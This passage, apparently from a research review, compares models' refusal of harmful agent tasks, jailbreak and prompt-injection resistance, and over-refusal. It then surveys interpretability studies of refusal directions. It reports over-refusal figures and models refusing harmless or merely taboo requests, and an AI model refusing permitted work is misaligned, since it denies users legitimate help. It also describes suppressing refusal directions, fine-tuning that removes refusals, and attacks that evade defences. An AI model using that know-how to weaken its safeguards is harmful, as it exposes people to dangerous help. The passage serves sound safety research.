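| R-Judge and InjecAgent | +0.30 | 21 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | +0.02 | 18 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | −0.33 | 19 |

R-Judge asks a model to say whether a recorded agent run was unsafe. The scores in the table measure how well models recognise harmless runs, and they were almost unrelated to whether the same model completed harmful tasks. DualChem showed a similar gap in chemistry.

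R-Judge's usual headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe runs that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models, even though those five could tell safe from unsafe runs to some extent.

The study also shows how easily a trade-off can appear by chance. Across the first seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores was −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless runs were worse at avoiding harmful tasks. Across all 18 models, it was +0.02. When Wang, Han and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Comparisons of five or six finished models are even less reliable.

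### Harmful tasks and jailbreaks

The study found one strong relationship, which was that models that completed less of AgentHarm's harmful tasks also resisted jailbreaks better in a separate test of 50 forbidden prompts disguised in three known ways. To adjust for capability, the team ranked the models on each test, subtracted the ranks predicted by their scores on the two knowledge exams, and correlated the remainders. The correlation across 19 models was +0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 from resampling whole developers.

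General caution doesn't seem to explain the safety scores. AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation with over-refusal on XSTest (−0.01 across 17 models), though 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score well, and adjusting for scores on general-knowledge exams only partly corrects for this.

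The result is some of the best evidence across models that refusal of harmful tasks and jailbreak resistance go together, which is not very surprising because both tests measure whether a model helps with something harmful. Resistance to prompt injection had a much weaker link with jailbreak resistance, at +0.21, which could easily be chance. These two kinds of resistance also did not change together when Zheng and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

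### From correlation to transfer

Even a correlation of 0.72 is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer trained a model on one of the two properties. Suppose that each model's refusal score is E + U and its jailbreak resistance score is E + V, where E is the developer's overall effort on safety, and U and V are other influences, unrelated to E or to each other. If E, U and V have equal variance, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.5, even if training on refusals never affects jailbreak resistance.

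The developer seems to matter a lot. Wang, Han and colleagues also compared about 40 models from 12 developers. Among developers with at least three models, which developer made a model accounted for roughly 57% of the variation in jailbreak rankings that remained after adjusting for knowledge. This could reflect differences in companies' training data or policies, or in model abilities that the exams didn't measure.

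Models from one developer are also not independent cases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' full set of 192 models includes 36 from Qwen and 19 from Mistral, many of which probably share training data and methods. The set therefore contains far fewer than 192 independent examples of safety training. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole model families when they calculated their margins of error.

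Differences in capability can make safety scores correlate positively or negatively. More capable models may better understand both a policy and a disguised request, which would raise two safety scores together. They may also carry out harmful tasks more successfully, which would lower one score and leave another unchanged. Adjusting for exam scores only partly corrects for this, because exams don't measure how well a model plans or uses tools.

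Two measures that rise together across models can move in opposite directions when a single model is trained. Models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too, but when Wang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on trick questions, it gave fewer unsafe answers and also refused fewer harmless prompts. The correlation, like the line through Plaut's models, describes existing models and doesn't limit what better training could do.

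Item response theory could be more useful for tracking a single model through training. Answers to about ten prompts, each chosen according to the model's previous answers, predicted full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than answers to ten random prompts. This takes 97% to 99% fewer prompts than running the full benchmarks, so a developer could test refusal and over-refusal repeatedly during a training run and see whether they changed together. The developer would still need to check the predictions against the full benchmarks from time to time, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the prompts' difficulty from existing models, and training could change which prompts are hard for a model.

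## Whether refusals share a mechanism inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's parameters can examine what happens inside it when it refuses a request. If one mechanism produces refusals for every hazard, strengthening it should improve them all, including refusals of requests about biological and chemical weapons, and damaging it should weaken them all. If each hazard has its own mechanism, a developer can infer nothing about refusals of toxin requests from better refusals of fraud requests.

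### Directions in activation space

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a particular way of changing the numbers together.

Researchers estimate a direction for refusal by taking the model's average activations on harmful requests and subtracting its average activations on harmless ones. For example, if activations consisted of only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (2, 0), so only the first number would separate the two groups. Researchers can then add some of this difference to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering, and see whether its behaviour changes.

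*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled much of the refusal behaviour. Suppressing it reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it produced refusals of harmless ones. This suggests a single shared mechanism, but averaging over many kinds of harmful request tends to bring out what they have in common and hide what is specific to each.

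### Strengthening refusals directly

*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to make models safer. Its method, rank-one safety injection, edits the model's parameters once, without further training. If refusals of plain and disguised requests share a mechanism, the edit should improve both.

They estimated the direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. If μ is the average activation for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones, the direction is s = μ − ν. They calculated it at several layers and chose the version that most increased refusals of harmful requests without changing the model's replies to harmless ones too much, as measured by KL divergence. They then changed every matrix W through which the model writes to its activations:

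W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ.

Here ŝ is s scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of W's rows, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit changes the matrix's output for an input x from Wx to Wx + α(w̄ · x)ŝ. Since w̄ · x is the average of the numbers in Wx, an average of 0.4 and an α of 0.5 add a step of 0.2 along ŝ. The size of the step varies with the input, and a negative average reverses its direction, but every change lies along the same line, which is what "rank-one" means.

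The team tested nine chat models, and the table shows five of them before and after the edit. The last column uses 512 everyday instructions from Alpaca.

| Model | Plain harmful requests refused | WildJailbreak attack success | Everyday instructions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2%, 99.1% | 14.8%, 1.8% | 99.6%, 99.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5%, 92.7% | 18.7%, 7.5% | 99.2%, 95.9% |
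| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4%, 99.3% | 91.8%, 58.8% | 98.6%, 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.9%, 100% | 81.2%, 43.9% | 100%, 99.4% |
| Yi-6B | 81.3%, 99.5% | 89.4%, 44.6% | 99.6%, 97.7% |

Both safety properties improved in all nine models. Because the team changed only one thing in each model, this is good evidence that the two properties share a mechanism.

The two properties didn't improve equally, though. The team also edited models that another developer had trained to ignore safety. In one, based on Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate for plain harmful requests rose from 65.8% to 100%, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell only from 94.0% to 82.8%.

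Some of the improvement came from extra caution, as seven of the nine models answered fewer everyday instructions after the edit. For Llama-3.2-1B, d′ stayed at about 3.2, which is consistent with the edit only moving the refusal threshold. For Yi-6B, d′ rose from about 3.5 to 4.6, so a threshold change may not fully explain that result. Everyday instructions are also an easy test of over-refusal, because few resemble harmful requests.

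Average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness changed by less than one point for eight models and rose by about 1.4 points for Yi-6B. None of these tests measures instruction following, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edit made the models worse at meeting a prompt's constraints.

The direction also carried over between languages, but unevenly. In Yi-6B, a direction estimated from English requests raised refusals of harmful Arabic requests from 34.6% to 77.8%. One estimated from Arabic requests raised the Arabic figure only to 50.9%, but raised refusals of harmful English requests from 81.3% to 100%. Krasnodębska and colleagues similarly found that English training protected a model better in Latvian than Latvian training did.

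The edit also helped refusals survive fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on harmless instructions lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused from 99.8% to 82.7%. The model still refused 98.6% when Abu Shairah and colleagues made the edit before fine-tuning, but only 85.5% when they made it afterwards, perhaps because fine-tuning had already disturbed the activations that the edit relies on.

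### Different kinds of refusal

According to *Minionese* (2026), later research by Wollschläger and colleagues in 2025 found families of directions that can each control refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned harm, such as hate speech or help with crime, and others concerned questions that were incomplete or asked for something the model couldn't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Refusals on safety and policy grounds were more similar to each other than to the rest.

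Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions had much the same effect. The team used a test on which Gemma, before steering, refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. After strong steering along each direction, it refused at least 92% of both groups. The style of refusal varied by direction, with one producing replies about safety, for example, and another replies about not being human.

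This looks much worse than the small losses in Abu Shairah and colleagues' experiment, but the tests differed. The model had already mistakenly refused half of Joad and colleagues' harmless requests, and their steering was strong enough to push nearly every request over the threshold. Weaker steering changed fewer replies, but refusals of harmful and harmless requests still rose together.

Joad and colleagues also broke the activations into smaller components and found a core that many kinds of refusal shared, along with components specific to one or a few kinds. Weakening a direction taken from one kind usually left most refusals across the whole set in place, whereas weakening what the kinds had in common removed most of them. Refusals therefore seem to have both shared and separate mechanisms. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar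 mixture for refusals caused by missing knowledge and refusals caused by harm.

Different kinds of harm also appear to share a representation inside models. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained simple classifiers on activations to detect 55 kinds of harm, including weapons. In almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the classifiers' directions. This resembles the single dimension that Zhang and colleagues found in multilingual safety scores.

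But the classifiers may have agreed partly because of their training data. The team trained each one to separate ten harmful prompts from ten everyday Alpaca instructions, so the common direction could partly represent the difference between sensitive subjects and ordinary ones. A classifier trained to separate dangerous from routine virology might have found a different direction. Shah and colleagues also removed each classifier's direction from the activations and trained new classifiers on what remained. The new classifiers were also accurate, so the first direction didn't contain everything the model represented about harm.

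Research from 2026 also shows that refusals in one domain can be altered with limited effect on refusals in others.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A model might represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so recognizing harm and refusing may be separate steps, which none of the directions described so far distinguishes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the two steps at different points in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. Activations at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

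To test whether the difference affected behaviour, the team asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "no" to "certainly". Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "no", though it could make the model refuse the request. The refusal direction therefore seems to control refusing without changing the model's judgement of harm.

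This would explain several behavioural results. Models that had lost their refusals after harmless fine-tuning recovered them with a few safety examples, and models tested on DualChem often recognised a risk but answered anyway. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning designed to remove refusals left the model's internal judgement of harm largely unchanged. In such cases, the link between judging a request harmful and refusing it is missing. The same seemed to be true when refusal training failed to make models use what they had already learned about disguised requests.

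Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tried to strengthen that link. For each harmful request, they measured how closely the activations pointed along the harm direction (p_harm) and the refusal direction (p_ref), then used LoRA to reduce

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is the minimum they wanted for both. Suppose m is 0.3, p_harm is 0.4 and p_ref is 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.2, so training pushes the model towards refusing a request it already represents as harmful. For harmless requests, training penalises any positive value of either measure, which should discourage over-refusal. The team applied the same rule to the start of the model's reply, because some requests that the model hadn't registered as harmful did register once it began to answer.

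The table compares this method with supervised fine-tuning on the same requests. Attack success is the average over four kinds of jailbreak, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Model and training | Attack success | Over-refusal | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 52.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 45.7% |
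| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 51.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning made both models harder to jailbreak but increased over-refusal and worsened instruction following. HARC improved jailbreak resistance more, reduced over-refusal, and lowered instruction-following scores by only one to three points. The trade-off in the supervised versions therefore came at least partly from the training method.

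The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linking harm and refusal, because HARC included a KL penalty on harmless prompts that the supervised version lacked. That penalty alone could have preserved much of the instruction following. HARC also trained the model to recognise harm better, so the gain in jailbreak resistance may not come only from a stronger link to refusal.

HARC's weakest result supports the idea that refusal depends on recognising harm first. Requests disguised in one particular way produced almost no signal along either direction, and HARC lowered that attack's success rate against Llama only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues note that their method can only strengthen a signal that is already there. They didn't test attackers who knew how the defence worked, and further fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data could undo it.

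### What partial sharing means for biology and chemistry

If refusals on different subjects share only part of their mechanism, safety training on one subject should spill over to others, but unevenly. For example, if the refusal directions for fraud and toxins had a cosine of 0.5, a step along the first would move the activation half as far along the second. That might be enough to make the model refuse an obvious request for a toxin but not a borderline question. Damage to refusals on one subject should also spread unevenly to others.

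*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on hazardous subjects. They estimated a refusal direction for Llama-3.1-8B from a general set of prompts, then measured its cosine similarity with the activations for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions. The similarity was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and 0.34 for plainly harmful ones. For open-ended technical questions that the model refused most of the time, it was 0.11 to 0.12.

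The refused questions activated the general direction, and those the model refused more often activated it more strongly. But their activation was only about a quarter of the way from that of harmless prompts to that of plainly harmful ones. Refusals of technical questions may rely partly on something other than this direction. Or the mechanism may be the same but respond less strongly because the questions were less obviously harmful. They came from an exam on hazardous knowledge and expressed no bad intent. A second model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same ordering only weakly.

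Models may also refuse biology questions for reasons other than biological danger. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) found that some models refused questions about substances that are tightly controlled by law but not biologically toxic, such as psilocybin, more often than questions about hazardous biology. This was a small audit by one researcher, but it suggests that strengthening a model's existing biology refusals could mostly make it more likely to refuse taboo subjects.

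A developer who improves general refusals therefore has some reason to expect better refusals of weapons requests, but would need to test biology and chemistry separately to know reliably how much better.

### How far this applies to frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues' original finding holds in models with up to 72 billion, and HARC also worked on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. But Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where different kinds of refusal might be further apart. Rank-one safety injection had a smaller effect on the largest model tested, cutting WildJailbreak success by 11 points for Qwen2.5-32B compared with 37 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Two models can't establish a trend, but the difference is a reason not to assume that results from small models will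 carry over to larger ones.

Evidence from inside commercial models is scarce because outsiders can't inspect them. At Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, now old model, 129 two-choice questions, which it answered perfectly. When a statement of harmful intent came first, accuracy fell to 48.1%, although the model usually still represented the right answer internally. The team traced much of the effect to an interaction between components that detect harm and a separate component associated with refusing and offering an alternative. Similar interactions appeared when users asked for a medical diagnosis or help with fraud.

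This is consistent with harm and refusal being separate inside the model, and with refusals on different subjects sharing part of a mechanism, but Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise treat accounts of how safety training changes a model's internals as hypotheses about particular models and interventions rather than settled explanations.

Newer models may also refuse differently. Many of these studies measure activations just before a reply begins, but a reasoning model can recognise a problem and change its response after hundreds of words of reasoning. A direction measured before that reasoning starts could miss much of what determines whether the model refuses.
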